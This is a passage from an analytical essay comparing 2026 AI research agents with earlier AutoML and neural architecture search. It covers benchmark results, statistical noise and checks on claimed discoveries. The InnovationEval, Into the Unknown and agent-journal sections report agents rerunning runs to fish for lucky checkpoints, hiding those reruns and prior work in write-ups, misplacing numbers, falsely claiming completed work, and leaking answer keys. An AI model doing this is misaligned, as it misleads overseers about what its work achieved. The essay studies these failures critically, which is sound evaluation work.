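The companies' internal figures don't yet separate the two inputs. OpenAI reports that experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 were at their highest since its records began in January 2025, but its compute had also grown significantly. It calls compute "another gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

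Premise 3 is therefore partly true with respect to the compute that evaluation requires. It is a weak reason to doubt that agents will make existing training recipes more efficient, because small runs reveal such improvements fairly well. It is a stronger reason to doubt forecasts that agents will discover the next Transformer without a large increase in compute, because they would have to recognize its value from small runs, where most of that value doesn't yet appear.

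## Agents against tuned and random search at equal budgets

Premise 2 also holds that AutoML's gains shrank against strong baselines. Li and Talwalkar (2019) provide the clearest evidence in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*. They pointed out that NAS papers had compared their methods with weak versions of random search, which either got only a few tries or wasted time training every candidate in full. They ran a better version, which stops training unpromising designs early. With about as much compute as the NAS method DARTS needed, it reached 2.85% error on CIFAR-10, compared with a published 2.89% for ENAS, a leading NAS method. On a standard text collection, its perplexity was 56.4, compared with 56.3 for ENAS. DARTS was still better, but by much less than earlier comparisons had suggested.

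Later that year, Yang and colleagues also found that searched networks barely beat random ones. They trained just eight random networks with their most elaborate training recipe, and the best reached 98.15% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a quarter of a point below the best published result. So a good training recipe could achieve much of what NAS papers had credited to the search.

### Nine methods on the autoresearch task

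In March 2026 Ferreira and colleagues ran the same kind of test on autoresearch. They ran nine methods on Karpathy's task, each for 24 hours of training time on one GPU and with three random seeds. All started from his configuration, which had a val_bpb of about 0.991. Most runs had time for about 300 trials. Methods that often ran out of memory completed more, because a crash took less than 30 seconds.

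Eight of the methods worked within a fixed list of 14 settings. Four of these were classical:

- Random search picks values at random.
- TPE, a standard optimizer from 2011, sorts past trials into good and bad, then proposes values that are common among the good ones and rare among the bad.
- SMAC predicts scores with a collection of decision trees.
- CMA-ES draws its proposals from a bell-shaped cloud of settings, which it moves and stretches toward whatever has worked.

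Three more used a language model. Two were versions of LLAMBO, in which the model predicts how well settings will perform, and the third was an agent that reads the history and picks the next values. The eighth, Centaur, is a hybrid. Only the ninth, like Karpathy's agent, could rewrite the training code. The main runs used Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, and the researchers repeated some runs with stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6.

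The differences in val_bpb are tiny, so it helps to express each method's gain as a share of TPE's. TPE reached 0.9768, a gain of 0.0142. For a method that reached $v$, the share is

$$s=\frac{0.991-v}{0.0142}$$

| Method | Average val_bpb | Standard deviation | Share of TPE's gain | Trials out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur, Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 0.0012 | 120% | 17% |
| Centaur, Qwen 27B | 0.9763 | 0.0005 | 104% | 15% |
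| TPE | 0.9768 | 0.0019 | 100% | 11% |
| Code-editing agent, Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 | 0.0027 | 99% | 5% |
| SMAC | 0.9778 | 0.0020 | 93% | 36% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 0.0036 | 88% | 16% |
| Code-editing agent, Qwen 27B | 0.9814 | 0.0046 | 68% | 12% |
| LLAMBO, original version | 0.9862 | 0.0041 | 34% | 48% |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 0.0021 | 26% | 56% |
| LLAMBO, Optuna version | 0.9882 | 0.0012 | 20% | 61% |
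| Agent limited to 14 settings, Qwen 27B | 0.9904 | 0.0002 | 4% | 1% |

Random search did badly on this task, unlike in NAS, because more than half of its configurations didn't fit in memory. A proper optimizer is the strong baseline here.

The agent limited to the 14 settings failed for the opposite reason. It almost never crashed, but it explored very little. On a scale where each setting's range has length 1, its consecutive proposals were 0.057 apart on average, compared with 0.413 for TPE. It spent 24 hours making small adjustments to Karpathy's configuration. The original version of LLAMBO explored widely, but it crashed almost as often as random search even though it had information about which earlier trials had crashed.

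The most important comparison is between TPE and the code-editing agent with Opus 4.6, and three runs each can't separate them. Their averages differ by 0.0002, while the standard error of that difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0027^2+0.0019^2}{3}}\approx 0.0019$$

or nearly ten times as large. The paper's conclusion that code editing "does not close" the gap to the classical methods is therefore stronger than its data allow. With this much variation, even a true difference of 0.001, which is 7% of TPE's gain, would take nearly 90 runs of each method to detect reliably.

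The setup favored each side in some ways. The 24-hour budget covered only training, so the language models' own computation did not count toward it, which helped them because TPE needs almost none. But TPE benefited from a search space that people had prepared. A script found the 14 settings by their all-caps variable names, which worked because Karpathy had already written the main settings that way. Ferreira and colleagues set the permitted ranges by hand. The language models also had no tools for looking up papers or documentation. The comparison covers only one small task, on which even the best method lowered val_bpb by less than 2%.

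### How Centaur combines the two

In Centaur, CMA-ES proposes a configuration for every trial. On 30% of trials, a language model receives that proposal along with the center, size and shape of CMA-ES's sampling distribution, the five best configurations and the last 20 trials. The model can replace the proposal, and it nearly always does. CMA-ES updates on the result either way.

In one trial, CMA-ES proposed a batch size of 61 and long-range attention in every layer. The model changed the batch size to 64, which suits the hardware better, and switched to short-range attention, which needs less memory. The result was the best so far in that run. CMA-ES works only with numbers, so it has no basis for choosing 64 over 61 until it has tried both.

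It is less clear that such knowledge explains Centaur's lead. In the same run, the model's proposals were slightly less likely to set a new best than the others (6 of 88, compared with 18 of 187). The smallest version of Qwen, with 0.8 billion weights, gained nothing when it edited code by itself. Yet a Centaur that used it on 10% of trials reached 0.9744 over two runs, almost as good as with Opus 4.6. Even a weak model may have learned something useful about batch sizes, or CMA-ES may benefit from any occasional push into a different region. Replacing the model's suggestions with random ones would help to tell these explanations apart, but none of the nine methods did this. Too many suggestions from the model did harm. When the 27B model handled 80% of trials, Centaur reached only 0.9902, much worse than CMA-ES alone.

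### More runs and newer Claude models

By May 2026 Ferreira and colleagues had increased the number of runs to between five and eight for most methods and added Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. TPE now averaged 0.9755. The three methods that used Claude compared with TPE as follows.

| Model | Agent limited to 14 settings | Code-editing agent | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0.9757 | 0.9753 | 0.9738 |
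| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9764 | 0.9800 | 0.9780 |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.9752 | 0.9790 | 0.9764 |

The code-editing agent with Opus 4.6 was now 0.0002 ahead of TPE instead of 0.0002 behind, and the difference was still well within the noise. The agent limited to 14 settings improved far more, from 4% of TPE's gain with Qwen to between 94% and 102% with the three Claude models. So the poor results originally found for language models inside a fixed search space were mostly due to using a weaker model.

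Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both did worse when they could edit the code than when they couldn't. Five runs are too few to be sure of this, but it suggests that a bigger search space isn't always an advantage. Centaur stayed in first place with Opus 4.6 but fell behind TPE with the other two models. Its lead with Opus 4.6 could be luck, because a one-sided test gave a p-value of 0.055, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and this was the best of nine comparisons.

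### Simple sampling against code evolution

A baseline can also use a language model. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, asked whether evolutionary search adds anything to the model that writes the code. Their first baseline, independent sampling, asks a model for many separate programs and keeps the best. Their second, sequential sampling, also shows the model a random selection of its earlier programs that ran successfully. The central idea of evolution is to give high-scoring programs a better chance of being developed further, and neither baseline does this.

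They compared both with specialized systems: ShinkaEvolve, an open-source relative of AlphaEvolve, and AIDE, an agent built for machine learning competitions.

| Tasks | Budget per task | Specialized system | Independent sampling matched or beat it | Sequential sampling matched or beat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical bounds | $20 of model use | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Machine learning competitions | 24 hours on one GPU | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
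| Optimization contests | 50 programs | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Independent sampling was clearly too simple for the competitions, which are the tasks closest to AI research. It beat the median human entrant in four of the ten, while AIDE and sequential sampling each did so in eight, so learning from earlier attempts evidently mattered. ShinkaEvolve ran only once on each mathematical problem because of the cost, so the count of six out of nine is rough.

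In a fourth test, the systems designed scaffolds (sequences of calls to a small language model) for answering competition mathematics questions. On new questions, all of these scaffolds did worse than simply asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. The searches had tested each scaffold on too few questions, so they mostly picked ones that had scored well by luck. When the researchers evaluated the winning scaffolds ten times instead of three, the chance that ShinkaEvolve's scaffold would beat the one from independent sampling was 49%.

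These results count against elaborate search procedures but not against language models, since a model also wrote every program in the baselines. In NAS, most of the credit belonged to the people who built the search space, whereas here much of it belongs to the model and most of the rest to whoever formulates the problem. On one of the mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines all lowered a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, and ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482, a further improvement about twenty times as large as the first.

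### Fewer trials and stronger agents

In several comparisons from the second half of 2026, agents clearly beat the classical optimizers. *AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan et al., 2026) took 30 tasks from published research code and gave every method five tries at improving the settings. A score of 0 means no improvement over the starting settings, and 1 means matching the reference result reported for that code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.407 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.305. The best classical method scored 0.018, and TPE scored −0.113.

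This is a harsh test for TPE, which can't learn much from five trials. The score also depends on the last trial instead of the best one. An agent can use its last trial to return to something that worked, while TPE uses it as another exploratory trial. So the benchmark mostly measures a method's prior knowledge. Qwen3-32B, for example, kept about a third of its score when Huai and colleagues hid the results of its own trials.

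TPE had more time in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), where both methods tuned the training of a language model. The language-model tuner reached 0.9780 bits per byte on its tenth trial. TPE reached 0.9808 on its twenty-second trial and didn't improve in the remaining eight. This was one configuration of one experiment, though, and Ferreira and colleagues' results show how much such searches vary from run to run.

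The broadest of these comparisons, from October, is *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which tested an agent based on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on five kinds of optimization problem. On hyperparameter tuning, the agent scored 0.554, compared with 0.432 for the best classical method (a form of Bayesian optimization), 0.344 for TPE and 0.273 for random search. Most of the score depends on the best result so far, averaged over the whole run, so a fast start raises it. On a single tuning task also given to newer and larger models, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.617 against 0.585 for Bayesian optimization, but three of the seven language models scored lower than Bayesian optimization.

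Two further experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest that the agent's advantage comes mostly from knowing what the settings mean and from how it starts the search. When they hid the names of the task and its settings, the agent's average score on six practical tasks fell from 0.595 to 0.465, which removed roughly four-fifths of its lead over Bayesian optimization (about 0.43). They also let the agent start the search and had TuRBO, another classical optimizer, finish it. This scored 0.570, about the same as letting the agent continue (0.569) and much better than using TuRBO from the beginning (0.475).

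An agent starts with a good idea of which values are sensible, while a classical optimizer has to learn this from its trials. After a few hundred trials, as in Ferreira and colleagues' experiment, the optimizer has largely caught up. This fits what Jeong and colleagues saw in AgentNAS, where the language model found good architectures quickly and then stopped improving.

This makes the agents' advantage more relevant to frontier AI than the results on autoresearch suggest. If a lab can run only ten or twenty large experiments, a method that does well in the first few trials is more useful than one that does better only after many. But this assumes that what the agent knows about small published models also holds for large unpublished ones, which none of these benchmarks tested.

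### Two readings of a tie

The tie between TPE and the Opus 4.6 agent supports two different conclusions. A skeptic can say that a frontier language model, which uses far more computation per proposal, failed to beat a free optimizer from 2011. An optimist can say that a general-purpose agent matched a specialist without needing a human-defined search space.

Both readings are true, but they answer different claims. TPE can match the improvement in Karpathy's overnight run on the same task with no understanding of neural networks, so an improvement of this size is evidence only of competent tuning. The skeptic's reading is therefore the right reply to people who sometimes cite the run as a sign that agents can do research. TPE's result also supports the Hacker News commenter who told Karpathy that Bayesian optimization would have found most of the changes if someone had listed the right settings.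 His claim that it would be much faster holds only for the weaker model, Qwen. Ferreira and colleagues found that classical methods reached a similar result about four times as fast as the code-editing agent with that model.

The optimistic reading matters more if the claim is that agents will save researchers work. AutoML left people to list the settings and choose sensible ranges, and an agent doesn't need them to do this. Sometimes the useful change wouldn't have been on the list. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, had agents improve published models on 20 scientific benchmarks. On photographs of Mars, Claude Opus 4.6 replaced the network that locates volcanic cones with a different kind, and the detection score rose from 16.5 to 30.4. An optimizer could have found this change only if somebody had included the other network as an option. Such cases were a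 minority, however, and hyperparameter tuning was the most common strategy for all three agents whose methods Zhong and colleagues analyzed.

Premise 3's claim about strong baselines therefore still holds for tuning a known list of settings when trials take little compute. Forecasts that rely on agents for this work deserve less weight, since optimizers have been able to do it for years without causing rapid progress. The claim is much weaker where trials take a lot of compute or the options are hard to list in advance.

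### What a fair comparison must hold equal

An equal budget should include the resources the language model itself uses, as well as the number of experiments or their GPU time. If an agent thinks for one minute before each five-minute run, it completes 240 runs in 24 hours instead of 288, which is a fairly small handicap. The same minute would eliminate most of the runs if each experiment took seconds, but would be negligible for a training run that takes weeks. Comparisons that leave out the model's resource use overstate agents' performance most on the small tasks that researchers are able to test.

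The budget can also decide which method wins. In *VEHBench* (2026), a benchmark on designing devices that harvest energy from vibrations, CMA-ES scored 0.099 with six tries per task and lost to most frontier agents. With 40 tries it scored 0.305, although on a smaller set of tasks. A fair report would show results at several budgets.

Knowledge is harder to equalize. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing 26 circles into a square contains expert hints about which arrangements work well. It reached its best published result in all three runs with those hints, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. If only one of two methods were given the hints, their effect would be mistaken for a difference between the methods. Unequal human effort on a baseline and a new method can distort a comparison in the same way. Yang and colleagues found no report of how long the designers had spent tuning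 any of the eight NAS methods they tested.

To compare search strategies, researchers should also run every agent on the same language model. *FML-bench* (2026) runs six research agents, including autoresearch, on GPT-5.4, with 100 steps and three repetitions on each of 18 tasks. Researchers comparing language models with classical optimizers should set up the optimizer as carefully as the agent, with sensible search ranges and a good starting point.

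Finally, each method needs enough repetitions to keep luck from deciding the comparison. In NAS, when Yang and colleagues trained 32 random networks twice with different seeds, accuracy changed by an average of 0.13 points, enough to rearrange much of the ranking. Somebody other than the agent should also score the results on data the agent hasn't seen, because agents' own reports can be inflated.

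No comparison can hold everything equal, because an agent's prior knowledge is part of what makes it useful. Hiding the names of the settings helps show where the agent's advantage comes from, but the result is a poor guide to which tool a laboratory should use. A more informative experiment on Karpathy's task would have an agent read the training code, list the settings worth changing and choose their ranges. TPE would then search those ranges for the rest of the 24 hours, and its result would be compared with that of an agent that continued on its own. If TPE did as well, the agent's main contribution would be defining the search space, which AutoML never managed to automate.

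## Whether reported discoveries survive checking

When researchers compare search methods, they usually run the experiments and report the scores themselves. An agent that announces a discovery has often both run the experiments and written the report, so someone else has to check whether the gain exceeds measurement noise, whether the idea is new, and whether the mechanism described in the report caused the gain.

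A claim can pass one of these checks and fail another. Swish improved Ramachandran and colleagues' networks, but Elfwing and colleagues had already published its simplest form. Karpathy wrote that his agent's adjustments were not yet novel research but were all "real". But according to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, the changes that worked included new random seeds. The seed sets the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights, so an improvement from changing it is due to luck.

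### A gain from luck alone

Suppose an agent trains an unchanged method $n$ times with different seeds and reports the best score. If the scores are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the reported score will on average be

$$\mu+m_n\sigma$$

where $m_n$ is again the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws. The chance that the best run beats $\mu$ by more than $t$ is

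$$1-\Phi(t/\sigma)^n$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below $z$.

When Yang and colleagues retrained CIFAR-10 networks with a new seed, accuracy changed by an average of 0.13 points. The average gap between two draws from a normal distribution is $2\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about $1.13\sigma$, so a realistic value for $\sigma$, the standard deviation of accuracy across seeds, is about 0.115 points.

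| Runs of the same method | Average gain from reporting the best | Chance of a gain above 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 19% |
| 3 | 0.10 | 47% |
| 5 | 0.13 | 66% |
| 10 | 0.18 | 88% |
| 30 | 0.23 | over 99% |

Three runs are enough to produce, by luck, a gain as large as the 0.09 points by which Zoph and Le's widened network beat a DenseNet. Their result may not have been luck, but a single score for each network can't rule that out.

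The simplest fix is to rerun the winner with new seeds and report only the new scores, which on average removes the boost it got from lucky seeds. Averaging many runs also helps. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, a LessWrong post about a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible, averages 200 runs of each entry, which makes the noise about 14 times smaller than in a single run.

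### InnovationEval

In October 2026 Epoch AI published early results from InnovationEval, which tests whether agents can discover a machine learning method as good as one that people recently published. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own previous mistakes during post-training, the stage after pretraining.

As Owen and Bye describe, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had never seen the SDPO paper. Each agent received 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access to develop a new post-training method that beat a strong existing baseline. The agents had to come up with ideas, write the code, analyze the results and keep going until they succeeded or gave up.

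Of the two, only Sol improved on the baseline, achieving 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. But its method made training much slower, and part of the score came from repeating nearly identical runs. When Epoch compared scores at similar training times and excluded the repeats, Sol's share fell to 15%. Sol seems to have achieved even this gain by copying earlier methods it had access to.

Fable 5's method gained nothing. The apparent improvement came from reruns, which Fable 5 described in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved copy of the model). Both agents recognized in their transcripts that the reruns would falsely inflate their scores. In its write-up, Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing and for only some of the metrics, and Sol left them out of its own. Owen and Bye can't tell how much of this was deliberate cheating, confusion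 or incoherent behavior.

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) adds that the agents submitted the best result for each dataset, which further increases the role of luck in the reported scores. With four datasets and independent noise of equal size, picking the run with the best average inflates that average by $m_n\sigma/\sqrt{4}$, while picking the best run separately for each dataset inflates it by $m_n\sigma$, twice as much.

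The write-ups also failed the other two checks. Both described their mechanisms in detail even though the mechanisms did little, and both barely acknowledged existing work that the agents' reasoning showed they had used.

Before Epoch finished its report, newer models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by building on a partial reimplementation of SDPO, but its write-up didn't mention SDPO, even though it had searched the starting code for that name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several negative experiments. It then presented a different change as its main novelty, although that change contributed little to its score. In a separate experiment, Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result, so the agents had trouble executing a known idea as well as finding a new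 one.

The 15% is a poor estimate of how agents compare with human researchers in general, because it comes from one task and SDPO is a published success. People who tried to beat the same baseline and failed probably didn't publish, so the agents were compared with a human result already selected for success. A fairer comparison would give several human researchers the same baseline and the same 3,000 GPU-hours, then count all of their results. The evidence of misreporting is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the choice of SDPO.

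### Finding an idea or remembering it

InnovationEval requires only that a method be new to the agent, but a claimed discovery must also be new to the field. It is hard to tell whether a language model found an idea or remembered it. AutoML-Zero's search began with empty programs, so it found backpropagation without having seen it before. The same result from a language model would be no evidence of discovery, because backpropagation is described many times in its training data.

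Agents can evidently improve a training recipe a great deal without inventing a fundamentally new method. The AI company Prime Intellect cut off the internet for agents competing in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. In its earlier experiments, agents had struggled to produce new ideas, perhaps because they focused too much on existing submissions. Without the internet, none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the winning ingredients all resembled ones in the literature. But Fable 5 and Opus 5 did much better than the other models, partly because they chose experiments and interpreted noisy results better.

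The CIFAR speedrun results are somewhat more favorable. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly shortened the training schedule, from 10.5 passes over the data to between 9 and 9.75. According to *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, Fable improved a stronger solution with real innovations, which the two older models had been unable to do. The post also covers specification gaming, which means meeting a task's literal requirements while missing its purpose.

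The largest comparison of agents' ideas with people's comes from the twelve-week experiment led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, a site for discussing research papers. In the experiment, 936 agents run by 35 human laboratories wrote 936 studies and shared their code and data. The human operators chose topics and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers.

Maier reports that continual learning, teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones, was the agents' largest research thread. Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues compared 125 of the agents' studies on continual learning with 166 papers on the subject that major conferences had accepted.

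| | Agent studies | Conference papers |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting | 20% | 90% |
| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest baseline | 11% | 76% |

In most of their studies, the agents diagnosed a problem in a test setup they had built themselves and proposed no solution. Conferences select for novelty, while the agents' server accepted everything, so the comparison is partly unfair to the agents. But selection probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the study also reports that when agents and people asked the same question, only the people turned the answer into a method or benchmark that others could use.

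The difference was much smaller in a second comparison, with 202 human preprints that no conference had selected. Two Gemini models rated the human papers 0.39 points higher for novelty on a ten-point scale. But these judges read only the text, and text-only judges performed badly elsewhere in the study, so this result deserves less weight.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

A reported gain also has to come from the experiment the paper describes. In *Into the Unknown*, 114 of 135 submissions failed Lee and colleagues' honesty check. In 90 submissions the paper didn't match its code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 falsely claimed that the agent had completed some piece of work.

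A submission failed this check if it broke a single rule. When Lee and colleagues required submissions to meet only 90% of the rules, GPT-6 Astra's passes rose from 11 to 13 out of 15, GPT-5.6 Sol's from 6 to 9, and Claude Opus 5.5's from 4 to 9. The other six agents still had no passes, so strict grading explains only part of the failure rate.

The agents' unsupported results were mostly real values reported in the wrong place, not invented data. Alfaqeeh and colleagues labeled 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions by hand and found 53 without proper support. Of these, 47 were real values in the agent's files that belonged to a different experiment, metric or run, and six had no source in the files. After adjusting for how they had sampled the numbers, they estimated that misplaced values made up 81% of the unsupported results. In one case, a paper reported a single seed's result as an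 average over three seeds. In another, a paper gave a quantum circuit's overhead as 1.57, but the only match in the files was a log entry for a step that took 1.57 seconds.

Misplaced numbers are harder to catch automatically than invented ones. A program that looks for a reported number anywhere in the agent's files accepted 87% to 95% of unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a checker that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around the matching value in the files. Of the 85 numbers it certified, people judged 78 to be properly supported. It certified only about a third of the numbers that people could trace, so a number it can't certify may still be correct.

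This kind of checker would also miss the lucky reruns in InnovationEval, because the files would confirm that a lucky run's score did come from that run. Detecting the selection requires either the full list of runs or a new run.

The pass rate also depends on which model is the judge. Alfaqeeh and colleagues repeated the honesty check on a sample of 30 submissions, using Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge. It passed 12 of them, while the original judge, GPT-6 Astra, had passed 6. Both judges ranked OpenAI's agents first, Anthropic's second and the open-weight models last, so the ranking is somewhat more trustworthy than the exact pass rate.

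### Agents that check by running the code

Agents have been better at checking discoveries than at making them, as long as they run the code. The 936 agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to output files. Maier reports that when agents recomputed headline findings from those files, they reproduced every claim they tested. Of the 62 agents in the first laboratory, 20 openly corrected their own claims before publishing the study.

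One laboratory's agents also founded a journal. When its reviewers ran out of credit and stopped, the agent acting as editor read the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious fault in each within 15 minutes. One program looked up the answer key, another submission's prompt contained the functions that the model was supposed to discover, and a script in the third overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer. After seeing the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission and found leaked answers. The leak had caused most of that submission's reported gain, which had been well above the noise. Without it, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the remaining gain was not statistically significant.

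Reviewers that read only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because those versions discussed the limitation. Running the code gave much clearer answers. When a guest editor turned 276 criticisms into scripts and ran them on the authors' data, major criticisms overturned the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases and minor ones in 24 of 120.

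The agents were much worse at interpreting correct numbers. Of 552 abstracts that reported null results, 68% presented a non-significant result as proof that no effect existed. In one study, agents plotted thousands of errors from an overloaded service as a "collapse" of self-improvement. Many of the agents also ran on the same model families and shared blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent reviewers.

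### Which of the NAS remedies carry over

NAS researchers had similar trouble with noisy and irreproducible results and responded with shared benchmarks, released code and published seeds. These remedies also help with agents, but less than they did in NAS.

Dong and Yang trained the networks in NAS-Bench-201 in advance and published the scores. Anyone can test a search method by looking up these scores, which takes almost no compute and makes it easy to repeat a search hundreds of times. This is possible only because the set of networks is small and fixed, whereas nobody can train every program an agent might write in advance.

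Shared tasks with a fixed evaluator, such as the speedruns, still work for language-model agents, but they lose their value sooner because a model may have read the published solutions. The NAS controller started from random weights, so it could not have memorized an answer. InnovationEval lost much of its value as a test of discovery once models had trained on the SDPO paper, so it will need a steady supply of new human methods.

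Released code is more useful to checkers than it was in NAS, because an agent's working files can record nearly everything it did. Alfaqeeh and colleagues could trace individual numbers only because Lee and colleagues had released each agent's full directory. But Alfaqeeh and colleagues also cite a survey that found that few released systems expose the seeds, logs and intermediate results a checker needs.

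Published seeds are the weakest of the three remedies here. Li and Talwalkar released theirs so that others could reproduce their searches exactly. But if an agent tried 30 seeds and published the best one, anybody who uses that seed will get the same lucky score. A seed for the training code also doesn't reproduce the agent's choices, which depend on a language model that its developer may later change or withdraw. A checker can still test the final method without repeating the search, but has to use fresh seeds and run the method with and without the supposed mechanism, holding everything else fixed. At the noise level in Yang and colleagues' networks, reliably detecting a contribution of 0.1 points would take about 20 runs of each version.

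### How far cheap checking helps

The best reply to all this is that checking agents' work takes little money or computing, and that both checkers and agents are improving. The agents' journal handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, less than four cents each, although the text-only reviews proved unreliable. Lee and colleagues needed about 1,943 hours of computing to generate their submissions and only 63 to evaluate them. If an agent produces a hundred claims and two are right, a laboratory with a cheap and accurate checker can still benefit.

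Many of the faults also look fixable. Alfaqeeh and colleagues argue that inserting numbers into a paper directly from the result files, instead of retyping them, would prevent most of the misplaced values they found. Owen and Bye call progress "exceptionally fast" and write that recent models score far better than models would have a year ago. Their own results can't show how fast progress has been, because the newest models had memorized the answer.

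Claims are easiest to check when a program can test them in a short run. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes agents that, within weeks, produced research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimization theory and physical science. The researchers estimated that a full review would take them months. A computer can check a formal proof, but people still have to decide whether the theorem is the one they wanted and whether it matters.

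Even a claim about a standard metric can stay unsettled. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes ten thousand agents whose only task was to improve language-model pretraining. One lab reported a method that needs roughly 30% less compute to train a model of equal quality, but the labs that tested it don't yet agree that it works. If it does, it would be far more important than anything in Karpathy's overnight run.

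Public claims are also a selected sample. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, warns that reports of AI's contributions to AI research are biased toward successes. The best-of-$n$ problem therefore applies to projects as well as training runs. AutoML's published record has the same bias, so comparing the most famous results from each period won't remove it.

AutoML's gains shrank when other people reran the comparisons, and several of the agents' gains have shrunk in the same way. This is a good reason to discount an announcement until somebody outside the project has tested it, but a weaker reason to discount forecasts about future agents, because better tools and models can reduce poor record-keeping and inflated claims. The shortage of new ideas in the 936 studies is more relevant to those forecasts, since better checking would not supply the missing ideas.

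### Questions to ask about a claimed discovery

- How many runs did the agent make, and where are the results of the ones it didn't report?
- Does the gain remain when somebody else runs the final version with new seeds?
- Did the baseline get equal tuning, compute and training time?
- Could the model have learned the answer from its training data, the starting code or the internet?
- Which published method is closest, and what does the new one do differently in the code?
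- How much of the gain disappears when the checker removes only the claimed mechanism?
- Which run produced each headline number?
- How many similar projects failed without anyone announcing them?

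## One step of research or many

An unreliable agent can still save a researcher a lot of time if it takes over enough of the work. AutoML could save only a little, because it automated one step of a research project, the choice of settings or architecture. A research agent can take part in most of the steps, and it starts with knowledge from the published literature. The analogy between the two is weakest here, because AutoML never attempted most of the work that forecasters expect agents to do.

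### The steps of a project

The six phases that OpenAI takes from Epoch AI make a convenient checklist.

| Phase | AutoML | Research agents in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decide what to work on and what to continue | Nothing | Little: people set the priorities |
| Design ideas and specifications | Proposes settings or architectures from a space that people defined | Propose methods and plan experiments, mostly by adapting published work |
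| Build code and datasets | Assembles networks from ready-made parts | Write and repair research code, with uneven success |
| Run training and evaluation | Trains and scores each candidate | Launch runs, watch them and fix crashes |
| Analyze the results | Uses the scores to choose the next candidate | Compare results and look for causes, but often conclude too much |
| Communicate the findings | Nothing | Write whole papers, often with misreported results |

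Calling AutoML "one step" is a simplification because it appears in four of the rows, but in all four it helped make the same decision. Zoph and Le's search could train 12,800 networks, but it couldn't clean the dataset or work out why a result looked strange. To automate a different decision, people had to write a new search space and often a new evaluator, whereas a researcher using an agent only has to write a new instruction.

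This is possible because the agent's training text covers every phase. That prior knowledge may even help it choose between ideas. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. But the systems were given both ideas, which made the task easier than deciding what to work on.

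### How much a partial speedup is worth

Suppose a project takes one unit of time, and a tool makes a share $p$ of the work $s$ times faster. That share now takes $p/s$, while the rest still takes $1-p$. The whole project therefore becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The values below are illustrative.

| Share of work sped up ($p$) | Speedup of that share ($s$) | Overall speedup | Share of the new total that the other work takes |
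|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Unlimited | 1.11 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1.67 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 1.96 | 98% |
| 0.75 | 5 | 2.50 | 63% |

If choosing settings and architectures takes a tenth of a project, an AutoML system that did it perfectly and instantly would make the project only 11% faster. So if AutoML had little effect on the speed of the whole field, that is weak evidence that automation works badly, because the share of the work it automated, $p$, may have been small.

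But the formula counts only time saved. A search could also have sped up the field by finding something as valuable as the Transformer, even if it saved researchers little time. AutoML searches could have made such a discovery but didn't, and their narrowness only partly explains why.

When a tool speeds up only part of the work, the rest takes up a larger share of the total time. If the tool does half the work five times faster, the other half takes up 83% of the new total. Making the tool another ten times faster raises the overall speedup only from 1.67 to 1.96, and no tool limited to that half can raise it past 2. Extending the original tool to another quarter of the work raises the overall speedup to 2.5. OpenAI expects its own researchers to spend more of their effort on the least automatable tasks, which will become the important bottlenecks.

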